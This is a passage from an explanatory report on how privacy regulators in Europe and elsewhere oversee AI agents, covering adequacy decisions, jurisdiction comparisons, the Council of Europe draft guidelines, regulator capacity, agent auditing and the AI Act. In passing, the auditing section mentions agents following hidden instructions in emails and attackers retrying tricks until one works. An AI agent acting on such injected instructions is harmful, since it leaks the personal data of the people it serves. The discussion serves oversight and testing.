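DeepSeek also offers open-weight models. The Italian ban and the Berlin notice apply to DeepSeek's own service, not to downloaded copies. Running a downloaded copy can be better for privacy, since a model on a company's own machine need not send anything to China. But if an agent built on such a copy misuses data, an authority can pursue only whoever runs the agent.

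A government can still restrict the use of a foreign provider's models by giving orders to the users. The US Department of Homeland Security has ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, including other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's technology (KIberblick's *USA verbannen DeepSeek aus allen Bundesbehörden* (2026)). The order is based on a supply-chain security law and does not require DeepSeek's cooperation. European data protection authorities can order a hospital or a bank to stop using a model if that use breaks the GDPR, but they cannot ban a model because of where it comes from.

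Correcting the model itself is harder. The Berlin authority's annual report warns that removing someone's data from a published open model may require deleting every copy or retraining the model. No authority could find all the copies, so a person's objection is much more effective before training than after release.

An authority has the fewest options when a private person runs an open-weight agent at home under the household exemption. The Dutch warning about OpenClaw was aimed partly at such users, and a warning may be all an authority can give them. But most home agents still rely on companies. Many use a hosted model or an outside search service, and even one that runs entirely on a laptop needs an email provider to send an email and a bank to pay a bill. European email providers and banks can limit what software may do in a customer's account, whoever wrote it.

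## Are regulators and companies outside Europe following?

A company that has rebuilt its agent for European customers may sell that version everywhere, and legislators abroad may copy the rule that prompted the change.

When the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018, Microsoft gave consumers worldwide the law's main rights, such as seeing and deleting their own data. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from a contract with its Irish company to one with its American parent, which took them out of the GDPR's reach.

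Legislators have copied EU law more readily. Turkey's 2016 data protection law follows the EU's 1995 directive, and Brazil's 2018 law has much the same legal grounds for processing data as the GDPR and the same distinction between controllers and processors.

### Adequacy decisions

The EU rewards countries with similar laws through adequacy decisions, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. European companies can then send data there without special contracts. Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and the UK all have adequacy decisions. The EU and Brazil announced mutual recognition in January 2026, according to the *Abridged Report* (2026) of the Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation separate from the EU.

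Authorities in these places keep in touch with their European counterparts. Guernsey's authority met the European Data Protection Board in November 2026 as the regulator of a jurisdiction with adequacy status, and backed shared priorities on smart glasses and age checks, according to Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026).

But adequacy has done little to spread Article 22's restriction on solely automated decisions, the rule that matters most for agents. The Commission approved Japan in 2019, although Japanese privacy law had no general rule on such decisions, and South Korea in 2021, before Korea had adopted one. It reasoned that a European company that collects someone's data will usually make the decision itself, and so remains under the GDPR.

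The EU's scheme also has a competitor in the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum, which has its roots in the Asia-Pacific region and certifies individual companies instead of judging a country's law. Dubai's international financial centre, DIFC, has joined and describes itself as the first member from outside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group.

### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to regulate world markets without other countries' agreement. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), she distinguishes a de facto effect, where companies adopt the EU's standard everywhere because it suits them, from a de jure effect, where other governments write that standard into their own law. Companies that already meet the standard may lobby for such laws so that their local rivals face the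 same costs. The de facto effect depends on five conditions.

For AI agents, the EU easily meets the condition of market size, because it has about 450 million mostly well-off consumers and every large American AI company wants to sell to them. Its regulatory capacity (the expertise and powers to write and enforce rules) is less certain. The authorities have the powers, but companies have so far paid very little of what Ireland has fined them.

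To spread, the EU's standards must also be stricter than other countries', because a company that builds to the strictest rule can sell everywhere. Article 22 is stricter than most of its foreign counterparts. For the rest of what an agent does, the EU has few binding rules for others to follow, since the Spanish Rule of 2 and the list of actions that need approval are only recommendations. The EU may also relax its own law. noyb's *AI* (2026) reports that EU governments have backed a change to the GDPR which, in the group's view, creates massive loopholes for AI.

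Bradford's fourth condition is that the rule must regulate an inelastic target, meaning something that cannot easily move away. Consumers are one such target because they rarely emigrate to avoid a privacy law, whereas banks can shift money abroad to avoid a tax. The GDPR protects people according to where they are, so an agent company cannot avoid it by moving its headquarters.

Agents meet the fifth condition, non-divisibility, least well. It requires that a company find it illegal, technically difficult or too expensive to make one version for Europe and another for everyone else. A chemical manufacturer may prefer a single production line to two, but an AI company runs its product from its own servers and can switch a feature on or off based on where the customer's account is registered.

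### Features that reached Europe late

AI companies have repeatedly delayed or withheld products in the EU. Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries in May 2023 but to the EU only in July, after Ireland's DPC objected that it had received too little information about privacy. Meta said in June 2024 that it could not launch its AI assistant in Europe yet, and the assistant arrived in March 2025 without its image features. In July 2024 Meta also said it would not release its next models that could handle images in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment.

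The same has happened with agents. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, in the United States in January 2025. In February it added Brazil, India, Japan, South Korea, the UK and other countries, but not the EU. That April it let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, but at first not in the EU, the UK or Switzerland.

Some of these delays had causes other than data protection law. Apple held back its AI features in 2024 because of the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and brought them to European iPhones in April 2025. Companies also have an interest in blaming regulation for a late product. Whatever the reason, the companies kept selling the original version elsewhere, which is the opposite of a Brussels effect.

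Some safeguards are harder to vary by region. OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent to ask before significant actions, and training and testing a second model would probably be more of a burden than keeping the extra question everywhere. A company can still loosen this behavior through the instructions it gives the model in each country. Notices, deletion periods and choices about training data are even easier to vary, and the Irish reviews have mostly obtained changes of these kinds.

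Business customers may lead suppliers to apply European settings outside Europe. A Frankfurt bank with offices in Singapore and New York would probably rather audit one set of controls than three. If enough such customers ask, a supplier may make European settings the default in its corporate product, while its consumer product still differs from country to country.

### Six jurisdictions compared

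| Jurisdiction | Rule on automated decisions | What exists on agents | Action against an AI product |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Allowed on most legal grounds, with safeguards; stricter for special category data | The ICO's report of January 2026 | Preliminary notice to Snap over its chatbot in 2023; case closed in 2024 without a penalty |
| Turkey | Right to object to an unfavourable result of solely automated analysis | The authority's guidance of March 2026 | A court, not the authority, blocked some of Grok's answers in July 2025 |
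| Brazil | Right to a review, though not necessarily by a human | A general study of generative AI (2024) | The authority ordered Meta to stop AI training in July 2024 |
| South Korea | Right to an explanation and, in some cases, to refuse the decision | A general guide to generative AI (2025) | Fine on a chatbot maker in 2021; DeepSeek's downloads suspended in 2025 |
| California | Notice, access and, with exceptions, a right to opt out, for listed kinds of decision | No separate text; the rules cover an agent that makes a listed decision | The attorney general, not the privacy agency, sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over Grok in January 2026 |
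| India | None | The government's general guidelines on AI (2025) | The IT ministry ordered X to act on Grok's obscene images in January 2026 |

In half of these places, the body that acted against an AI product was not a data protection authority. The cases also differ in subject from most European ones, since the Indian and Californian actions concerned sexualised images and the Turkish court acted over insults to the president.

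### Brazil's order to Meta

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, is the best example of a regulator enforcing a law modelled on the GDPR much as Europeans enforce the GDPR itself. Meta paused its AI training plan in Europe in June 2024 but went ahead with the same plan in Brazil. On 2 July the ANPD ordered it to stop or face a fine of 50,000 reais a day, then about $9,000. The ANPD objected to Meta's reliance on legitimate interest, its poor explanations, the obstacles to opting out and the use of children's data.

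Meta switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil that month. The ANPD lifted the order on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, give everyone a simpler way to object, and exclude under-18s' data. Meta offered Europeans similar terms the following spring.

The episode is evidence for the de jure effect and against the de facto one. Brazil's law gave its data protection authority, the ANPD, arguments familiar to European officials, but Meta did not extend its European pause to Brazil until the ANPD forced it to.

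### Guidance from Turkey, rules from California

Turkey's authority, the KVKK, published its guidance on agents on 12 March 2026, three weeks after the Spanish guide. *Approaches Of Turkish And International Authorities To Agentic AI* (2026), a comparison by the Turkish law firm Egemenoglu, summarises the main points. The KVKK warns that an agent may draw on datasets that nobody planned to use, and that a company may have to reassess its legal ground for processing data as a task proceeds. An agent may also reveal sensitive facts or make anonymous data identifiable again by correlating sources. The KVKK recommends impact assessments where appropriate, and meaningful human involvement during development, at deployment and afterwards.

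These are the same concerns as in the Spanish and British texts, but with fewer instructions for engineers. To fill that gap, Egemenoglu advises companies to use the Spanish Rule of 2. The Spanish authority's recommendation has thus become legal advice in Turkey, where the authority has no power. American lawyers similarly used the FTC's settlements to advise companies that had not signed them.

But Egemenoglu gives a different version of the Spanish guide's rule, telling companies to carry out a high-risk assessment when an agent has two of the three properties. This version leaves out the guide's main point, that no agent should have all three without human supervision.

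South Korea was ahead of Europe on AI companies' use of private messages. In April 2021 its data protection authority fined the start-up Scatter Lab 103 million won, then about $92,000, over the chatbot Lee Luda. Scatter Lab had trained the chatbot on private messages that people had submitted to its other apps for an analysis of their relationships. Ireland's DPC obtained commitments on private messages more than five years later.

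California has written the most detailed binding rules of the six. Its privacy agency finished them in September 2025. They apply when software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Human review counts as human judgement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, examines it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Companies that already use automated systems for these decisions must comply from 1 January 2027, eleven months before the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems take effect.

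This is close to the test in the EU authorities' joint guidelines, and the employee who approves 600 insurance refusals a day would struggle to meet it. Her employer may not be covered, however, because the agency dropped insurance from the list during drafting. It also dropped an earlier version that covered software that only helped a human decide.

### What the authorities sign together

The Global Privacy Assembly, which has members from more than 90 countries, adopted three resolutions in Seoul in September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2025). Two concern AI, and authorities outside the EU submitted both. Canada's commissioner submitted the Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) for a working group, with Argentina, Belgium, France and the EDPS among the co-sponsors. Australia's commissioner submitted the Assembly's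 *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025), which covers training AI models, with support from Italy, New Zealand and others.

The resolution on oversight covers decisions "involving" AI, a broader category than Article 22's decisions based "solely" on automated processing. According to a summary by Bermuda's data protection authority, PrivCom, the resolution on training calls for lawful, fair, transparent, explainable and accountable handling of personal data.

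Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists South Korea, Turkey, the UK and the United States among the countries behind the oversight resolution. The British parliament had loosened the UK's rule on automated decisions three months before the resolution was adopted, and the United States had no general federal rule on them.

The Assembly adopted a resolution on agentic AI in Brussels in November 2026, according to CNIL's *AI and Education*. At the same conference it adopted one on AI in schools, which the CNIL describes in detail. The schools resolution's six commitments are to raise awareness, encourage members to write further guidelines, promote the resolution, work with international organisations, press for legislation, and share resources. None of them obliges an authority to investigate a school's software supplier.

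Authorities can also take a joint position without a conference. In February 2026, 61 of them issued a joint statement on AI-generated images of real people, according to the EDPS. A company can see from such statements that many regulators hold the same view, although each regulator still has to open its own case.

### The Council of Europe's draft on agents

The Council of Europe has produced the most specific international text on agents. Its data protection treaty, Convention 108, has parties outside Europe, including Argentina, Uruguay and Senegal, and Argentina's authority chairs the treaty's committee. According to the Council of Europe, Brazil reported in March 2026 that it had begun to compare its law with the modernised version of the treaty.

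A Council of Europe committee's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026), dated 12 May, cover systems built on large language models. They ask organisations to identify, assess, mitigate and monitor risks from development to decommissioning. Under the draft, completing a risk assessment does not make a system acceptable, and some uses should not go ahead at all. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Council of Europe draft LLM guidelines* (2026), interprets the draft as a warning that many familiar agent designs are hard to reconcile with long-standing principles.

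Rijo (2026) reports in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* that the draft had a separate section on agents by 26 August. Under the draft, an organisation should keep an inventory of every model, tool, memory store and data flow in the system. It should give each agent only the credentials its task needs, be able to revoke them immediately, and separate permission to read data from permission to change, send or delete it. Before an agent takes an action with significant or irreversible effects, a person with real authority to stop or reverse the action should review it.

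The travel company's agent would need such a review before it paid Marta a large refund or cancelled her holiday. This goes beyond Article 22 and resembles the Spanish guide's list of actions that may need approval. The texts may be similar partly because the same people write them. Isabel Barberá, one of the two experts behind the Council of Europe's work, also wrote the EDPB's 2025 report on language models.

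The committee planned to adopt the guidelines at its meeting of 18 to 20 November 2026, but by early December no published record confirmed that it had. Adoption would not make them binding. The draft says they "neither create new rights nor impose obligations additional to those arising under" the modernised convention, known as Convention 108+. The modernised convention had 34 ratifications in June 2026 and needs 38 to take effect. It would give people a right not to be subject to a significant automated decision without having their views considered.

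### Countries going another way

The UK has moved furthest from the rule on automated decisions it once shared with the EU. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifted the general ban on solely automated decisions and allowed them subject to conditions. Since February 2026, a company has been able to rely on its legitimate interests as the legal basis for such a decision. It must tell the person about the decision and let them give their views, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. The old restrictions remain for decisions based on special category data.

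Unlike its EU competitors, a British insurer that uses agents no longer has to show that automating its refusals is necessary for the contract, unless the refusals depend on health data.

The Commission examined the UK's decision to drop part of Article 22 before renewing the country's adequacy status in December 2025 until 2031. The UK therefore kept its data flows with the EU intact, and other countries that want an adequacy decision have probably noticed.

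India considered the European rule and rejected it. In 2018 an expert committee led by the former judge B. N. Srikrishna advised against a right to object to automated decisions. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 does not include one, although it requires companies to keep personal data accurate if they are likely to use it for a decision about someone. The Act also excludes personal data that people have made public themselves, so an Indian authority would have had little basis for an order like Brazil's against Meta. Most of the Act's duties on companies apply only from May 2027. A book by Darapaneni and colleagues on agents and data governance starts from Indian law and covers agents under the Act and its 2025 rules, alongside AI regulation in six jurisdictions.

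Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates the digital industry, published a governance framework for agentic AI on 22 January 2026, four weeks before the Spanish guide appeared. It gives the familiar advice that organisations should limit the tools and data an agent can reach and decide which actions, such as irreversible ones, need a person's approval. They should also watch for reviewers who have begun to trust the system too much.

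Singapore's framework is voluntary and does not depend on the country's privacy law, which has no general rule on automated decisions. The data protection commission is part of the authority that issued the framework, so AI governance and data protection are less separate than they look. Still, Singapore reached much the same advice as Spain independently. Both drew on the same ideas from computer security, and a regulator can advise that an agent ask before deleting a database without relying on the GDPR.

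Other governments have also turned to bodies outside data protection. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents. South Korea's science ministry administers the country's general AI law, which has been in force since January 2026 and requires human oversight of high-impact systems.

### One refund under seven laws

British law, the Assembly's resolution and the Turkish guidance now all refer to "meaningful human" involvement or oversight, but what a person can demand under each varies. Suppose the travel company's agent refuses Marta a €3,000 refund without any human involvement, and her mother's health has no bearing on the case.

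In the EU the company needs an exception to let the agent decide, most likely that the decision is necessary for the contract, and even then Marta can insist on human intervention. In the UK the company may let the agent decide, but she has the same right to human intervention afterwards. In Turkey she can object to the result. In Brazil she can ask for a review, but the company may let another program carry it out.

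A South Korean customer could demand an explanation but probably could not refuse the decision, because that right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract. A Californian would have no claim under the new rules, since they do not cover refunds. An Indian could complain only if the company had relied on wrong data.

These laws agree more on how companies must handle personal data than on when a person must approve an agent's actions. In most of these places, the company must tell Marta what it does with her information, keep it secure and correct mistakes. An authority there could therefore object to an agent that leaks her booking or stores too much about her mother. In nearly all of them, though, the advice that a person should approve an agent's irreversible actions is not binding, and the binding rules on human involvement apply to decisions about people. No general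 rule in any of the seven would require approval before Marta's own agent sent a private email to the wrong address.

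## Do the authorities have the staff, money and speed?

Rules about what an agent may remember or when it must check with a person have little effect unless an authority can spot a badly built agent, examine it and reach a decision while companies are still using it.

In *GDPR in practice* (2024), the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights reported on interviews with staff at data protection authorities in all 27 member states. Many said their authority had too few people to carry out its legal duties, and that handling complaints left little time to open investigations on its own initiative. Some authorities have grown since then, but the number of complaints has grown faster.

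### Staff, budgets and caseloads

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had 196 employees at the start of 2023 and 295 at the start of 2026. Its budget for 2025 was €29.12 million. New cases rose by 45% that year to 16,160, or about 55 per employee, up from 44 the year before, even though the DPC had hired 66 people. The DPC says many of the people who complained had used AI, which added to the volume and complexity of the documents they sent.

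France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has taken on extra work without extra staff. In 2025 it had 303 posts, a budget of €30.2 million and 20,150 complaints, or about 67 per post (CNIL, 2026). Before the GDPR it received around 7,000 complaints a year. Its president, Marie-Laure Denis, told a parliamentary committee in December 2025 that the budget had stayed flat since 2024 while EU laws kept adding tasks. She doubted that the CNIL could fully meet expectations without more resources (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 24*, 2025).

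Companies also notified 6,521 data breaches to the Irish authority and 6,167 to the French one. Including these, the Irish authority received about 77 new matters per employee in the year and the French one about 87, or roughly one every three working days. The averages include accountants and press officers, so investigators handle more than this, and a large inquiry can occupy several people for years. The two averages are not quite comparable, because an Irish "case" can be a request for advice, while the French figure, apart from breaches, covers only complaints.

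Germany's federal authority, the BfDI, is larger, with 386 employees according to heise's *BfDI*, a German news report. Complaints to it rose from about 2,500 in 2023 to 5,300 in 2025, according to its annual report, *34. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026). But most German companies answer to the state authorities, which are also busier. In Schleswig-Holstein, complaints rose by almost 40% in 2025 and breach notices by 29% (ULD, 2026).

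Luxembourg's National Data Protection Commission received 846 complaints in 2025, 40% more than in 2024, and 425 breach notices. It handled 1,909 complaints that year, so more than half must have been left over from earlier years. Its role is larger than the country's size suggests because it leads cases against Amazon.

### Is money the problem?

Campaigners doubt that the authorities can enforce the law effectively, even though their budgets have grown. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties pointed out in 2023 that the EU authorities' combined budget had doubled since 2016 to more than €320 million, according to Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech says Irish association*. noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) makes the same argument about the Netherlands, where the authority's budget grew by 62% in four years to almost €37 million in 2023, but its fines that year came to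 only €1.98 million.

The Dutch comparison is out of date. The authority's €825 million fine on Uber in August 2026 is about 22 times its entire 2023 budget. One decision can reverse the ratio of fines to budget, so a single year's ratio is a poor measure of an authority's work. The ratio also leaves out what an authority achieves without a fine, such as getting LinkedIn to scale back its AI training plans.

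Still, the campaigners are right that more money doesn't automatically produce decisions. An authority also has to be willing to use its powers, and authorities' records on this vary more than their budgets do. France and Ireland spend about the same, but the EDPB counted 84 French fines in 2025 and four Irish ones.

The DPC has asked for a further €10 million. According to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025), it compared itself with the European Commission, which had 270 people and €55 million for a single law, the Digital Services Act. The DPC had about as many employees and half the money for all of data protection, including cross-border cases. The comparison is fair, although the DPC made it in a lobbying document.

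### How long a case takes

The DPC took about two and three-quarter years to decide the WhatsApp case and about four for TikTok's transfers to China. National cases can be quicker, judging by examples in the EDPB's annual report. Austria's authority took 16 months to decide a case about Microsoft's education software in schools, and Estonia's took 19 months for one about a leak of customer data at a pharmaceutical wholesaler. A Finnish case about a bank's login system lasted around three years. A Danish case against the furniture company ILVA ran from 2018 to 2025 because it also went through the national courts and the Court of Justice.

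Austrian law gives the data protection authority (DSB) six months to decide a complaint, but noyb says that even a case about an illegal cookie banner commonly takes three years or more (noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU*). noyb is a frequent complainant and hardly neutral, but the DSB (2025) itself told the Austrian parliament that it had too few staff for its large number of cases.

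OpenAI replaced its Operator agent with ChatGPT Agent after six months. If an authority had opened a case when Operator came out in January 2025 and taken as long as the Austrian school case, it would have decided in May 2026, ten months after the replacement. If it took as long as the TikTok case, it would decide in early 2029. Even the 15-month limit that will apply to draft decisions in most cross-border cases from April 2027 is two and a half times as long as Operator's time as the company's main agent.

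How much this matters depends on what the authority objects to. A company's legal ground for reading mailboxes, or its policy on how long an agent stores information, can stay the same through several versions of a product, so a decision about either would still be useful years later. A finding that a particular model follows hidden instructions in 4% of emails would be out of date as soon as the company changed the model.

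### How many cases end in a fine?

noyb calculated that only 1.3% of the cases before European authorities between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. It used the EDPB's statistics and counted both complaints and investigations that the authorities had opened themselves. The share was 6.84% in Slovakia, 0.26% in Ireland, 0.10% in France and 0.03% in the Netherlands. For Spain, noyb compared 378 fines in 2022 with 15,128 complaints, which gives 2.5%.

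The French authority prefers to compare its sanctions with its inspections. Denis told parliament that the CNIL carried out 628 inspections in 2024 and 2025 and issued 550 corrective measures, including 148 sanctions, most of them fines. That is nearly one sanction for every four inspections. The two calculations cover different years, and some sanctions follow older inspections, but the results differ mainly because one calculation starts from complaints and the other from inspections. Most complaints never lead to an inspection, and many concern a single unanswered request that a letter can settle.

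The CNIL is very unlikely to look at a company with a badly built agent, but if it does, it will probably demand changes.

The EDPB's figures for 2025 show that a high rate of fines doesn't mean strong enforcement either. The averages here are the total divided by the number of fines.

| Country | Fines in 2025 | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €132.7 million |
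| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
| Netherlands | 4 | €1.2 million | €301,000 |
| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €140,000 |
| Germany | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,000 |
| Italy | 190 | €15.0 million | €79,000 |
| Luxembourg | 7 | €216,000 | €31,000 |
| Slovakia | 542 | €469,000 | €865 |

Slovakia fined more often than any other country, but its average fine was only about the price of a laptop. Ireland and France together imposed 88% of the European total of €1.16 billion. The EDPB's report also gives the total as €1.15 billion in its text, and it counts 84 fines in France, while the CNIL reports only 83 sanctions of all kinds. The EDPB has started a project to make the authorities count their work in the same way, partly to support their requests for more money.

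### Fines imposed and fines paid

The totals are for fines announced, not money received. DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026), a law firm's annual count, includes only fines that have become public, and warns that companies in most countries have successfully appealed some of them. In the Austrian postal service's case, for example, a lower court set the fine at €16 million in December 2024 after the country's supreme administrative court had annulled an earlier ruling, and the company appealed again (CMS).

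Ireland has the widest gap between fines imposed and fines collected. By January 2026, it had collected €582,500 of the €652 million in fines it imposed in 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). It had collected €815,000 of the €1.55 billion it imposed in 2023. About €17 million of the €20 million it had received in total came from fines imposed in 2022.

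Companies have 28 days to appeal, and most of the unpaid fines are waiting for a court, so non-payment doesn't mean that the companies are refusing to pay. The DPC doesn't lose money from the delay, because fines go to the Irish state. But a company planning its budget can treat an Irish fine as a cost it may have to pay in five years or not at all.

### What auditing an agent takes

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether the travel company's agent passes customers' health details to airlines. If the company keeps logs, she could start with those. They show which emails the agent opened and what it sent, but only for past cases. If it keeps none, she can pursue that failure instead, which is much easier to prove than a fault in the agent.

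To find out what the agent might do, she has to run it. She needs a copy with the same model, instructions and tools, connected to invented customers and a dummy airline system, because a test on the live system could move real flights. She also has to clear its memory between runs, or the first test will influence the second.

One run proves little, because the agent may handle the same email differently next time. If it makes a certain mistake, such as leaking somebody's health details, with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no mistake in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a mistake that happens once in a hundred emails, a hundred runs would miss it 37% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 300 runs. For a mistake that happens once in a thousand emails, it takes about 3,000. At that rate, a company that receives 2,000 emails a day would leak somebody's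 health details twice a day on average.

A computer can do 3,000 runs overnight and search the results for the word "operation". The inspector spends her time inventing realistic emails, deciding what counts as a mistake and reading the doubtful results. She then has to repeat this work for refunds, children's bookings and emails in Portuguese.

Resistance to deliberate attacks needs a different test, because an attacker who finds a trick that works once in 300 attempts will send 300 emails. The inspector needs someone who can think up attacks, and a clean result shows only that this person's attacks failed.

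The company can hand over its instructions and logs, but it may be unable to give her the model, which usually runs on the provider's servers. If the travel company is Spanish and the provider has its main establishment in Dublin, the Spanish authority may need help from the DPC, which received 1,015 requests for assistance from other regulators in 2025. When the provider updates the model, the test results no longer describe the agent that customers are using.

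An authority could avoid much of this work by ordering the company to run the tests and then checking a sample of the results, though it would still need staff who can tell a good test from a bad one.

### Who can do it?

France has one of the better-equipped authorities. The CNIL set up an AI team in 2023, but the team has only six people, and Denis says it will have to grow (CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026)). The CNIL is also working with France's cybersecurity agency, the research institute Inria and a government centre for digital expertise to develop PANAME, software that checks whether an AI model processes personal data (CNIL's *Annual report* (2026)). PANAME would help an authority apply the EDPB's test of whether a model is anonymous, but it would not detect an agent's mistakes, such as sending the wrong email.

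Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recruited technologists at two levels of seniority in 2025, and a deputy commissioner heads its technology unit. Its review of ChatGPT Agent, in which it asked OpenAI for a technical demonstration, seems to be the closest any European authority has publicly come to auditing an agent. A demonstration can confirm that a safeguard exists, but the company chooses what to show, and a few runs are unlikely to reveal a rare fault.

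Germany's BfDI opened a regulatory sandbox in early 2026 and has begun checking websites with partly automated tools. The EDPB has its own website auditing tool, and a new version released in 2025 lets colleagues share their results. Website checks are easier to automate than checks of AI agents because a page that sets a tracking cookie usually does so on every visit.

### What the authorities share

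The EDPB's Support Pool of Experts pays outside specialists to write reports, build tools and prepare training for all the authorities. In 2025 it published the results of seven projects and started nine more. One of the reports, by Kris Shrishak, explains how to test AI systems for bias and how to honour people's rights over their data. Two of the other projects produced training courses on AI, one for data protection officers and one for security staff and developers.

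The pool is useful but slow. Shrishak finished his report in March 2024, but the EDPB didn't publish it until January 2025. The courses took six months to appear, and the EDPB decided to put editable versions online as well because AI was changing so fast. In October 2025 the EDPB ran a training camp on AI auditing for 50 people from 24 countries. The CNIL and the EDPS described their own audits of AI models there, so some expertise exists and is starting to spread.

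The EDPB also has a small staff. In 2025 it had 47 people, counting those at the EDPS who support it, and a budget of €8.8 million. Isabelle Vereecken, who heads its secretariat, said she would advise her 2018 self to ask for more staff from the start.

Each year the authorities also investigate one subject together. In March 2025, 32 of them began examining how organisations handle requests to erase personal data, and 764 organisations took part. Some had no procedure for these requests, and some had not trained their staff. The report came out in February 2026, and its recommendations are not binding.

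### Can a small staff move an industry?

An authority may not need to inspect everyone, because a few companies supply most of the models that agents run on, and several of the largest are based in Dublin. If the DPC persuades one of them to make its agent ask before sending an email, thousands of its business customers get that safeguard without hearing from a regulator. The DPC's 180 AI reviews average 36 a year, and it expects more cases involving agents, as Woollacott reports. Its talks about private messages took only weeks.

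The GDPR also leaves companies to do much of the checking themselves, and a decision against one company can influence others. In a noyb survey of data protection professionals, 67% said a fine on their own company would push its managers towards compliance, and 62% said the same of a fine on another company. These are opinions gathered by a group that wants more fines, but they fit the American experience with FTC settlements.

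This reply is convincing for providers but much weaker for the businesses that use their agents. The provider doesn't decide which databases the travel company connects, how long it keeps the agent's notes or how many refusals an insurer's employee must review in a day. In France, 109,249 organisations have appointed a data protection officer, the person who advises an organisation on the GDPR and monitors its compliance. The CNIL carried out 323 inspections in 2025, and at that rate it would need 338 years to inspect each of them once. It also plans to spend half of its 2026 inspections on data security, which will catch some careless agents but not those that keep data secure and still make bad decisions.

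Impact assessments alone don't make up for the authorities' limited capacity. A company has to consult its authority only if an assessment shows a high risk that the company cannot reduce, so most assessments stay inside the company. The data protection officers who advise on them are often unsure about AI. In a 2025 French study, 60% of officers said they were often involved in AI projects, and officers expressed a strong need for technical and legal support.

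Authorities therefore depend on other people to tell them when something has gone wrong. Lower Saxony's authority, the LfD Niedersachsen, received 4,022 complaints in one year, of which 20 were its first about operators of AI systems (LfD Niedersachsen's *Zusätzliche Informationen zum Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026)). The number may be low because few people have been harmed, or because people have no way of knowing that an agent misread their letter. Breach notices have a similar weakness. About half of the Irish notices in 2025 concerned correspondence sent to the wrong recipient. An email agent might make the same mistake, but an authority that doesn't ask whether software chose the address will count it as a clerical error.

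The authorities could start cheaply with a joint investigation, asking a few hundred organisations which systems their agents can open, what the agents remember and which actions need approval. This would quickly identify organisations with no approval step, but it would miss those that allow too little time for approval, such as the insurer that gives its employee 48 seconds.

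## Will new legislation take the role away or enlarge it?

The EU is rewriting the two laws that matter most for AI agents, the AI Act and the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package that amends several laws together, and pitched it as saving €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). One part, the AI omnibus, changed the AI Act and has been in force since July 2026. The other part, the data omnibus, would change the GDPR, but the EU's institutions have not agreed on it yet.

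### When is an agent high-risk?

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. An agent is high-risk if it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety check. It is also high-risk if its maker intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes recruitment, managing workers, marking exams, credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, policing and border control.

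An agent with a listed use falls outside the category if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile anyone. For example, software that sorts job applications into folders by job title could fall outside it, but not if it also ranks the applicants.

The travel company's agent is not high-risk, because customer service is not on the list. The insurer's agent that proposes 600 refusals a day probably isn't either, because the list covers pricing and risk assessment for some kinds of insurance but does not include claims. A personal assistant that reads its owner's mail is not high-risk either. For these agents, the Act requires little more than disclosure that they are AI. The travel company has to let Marta know that she is dealing with a machine, but the Act does not give her the right to deal with a person instead.

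### What the Act means by human oversight

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, resist automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine too readily), ignore or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or something similar. The oversight measures must suit the risk and the system's degree of autonomy.

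Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it becomes dangerous and keep its logs for at least six months.

Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a person took part in a decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act depends on whether a person could step in. When the recruitment agent passes ten of 400 applicants to a manager, Article 14 requires that she be able to see the other 390 and bring any of them back, but not that she look at each one. The AI Act also sets no minimum review time, so it would not settle whether 48 seconds is enough.

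The AI Act goes further than the GDPR on explanations. Under Article 86, people can ask what part an AI system listed in Annex III played in a decision that significantly affects them, even if a human made the decision. That would close the gap Metikoš criticised after the Dutch Uber ruling, where adding a human reviewer freed the company from explaining its algorithm. However, the Act's fines are lower than the GDPR's, at no more than €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the high-risk duties.

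### Where agents fit the Act badly

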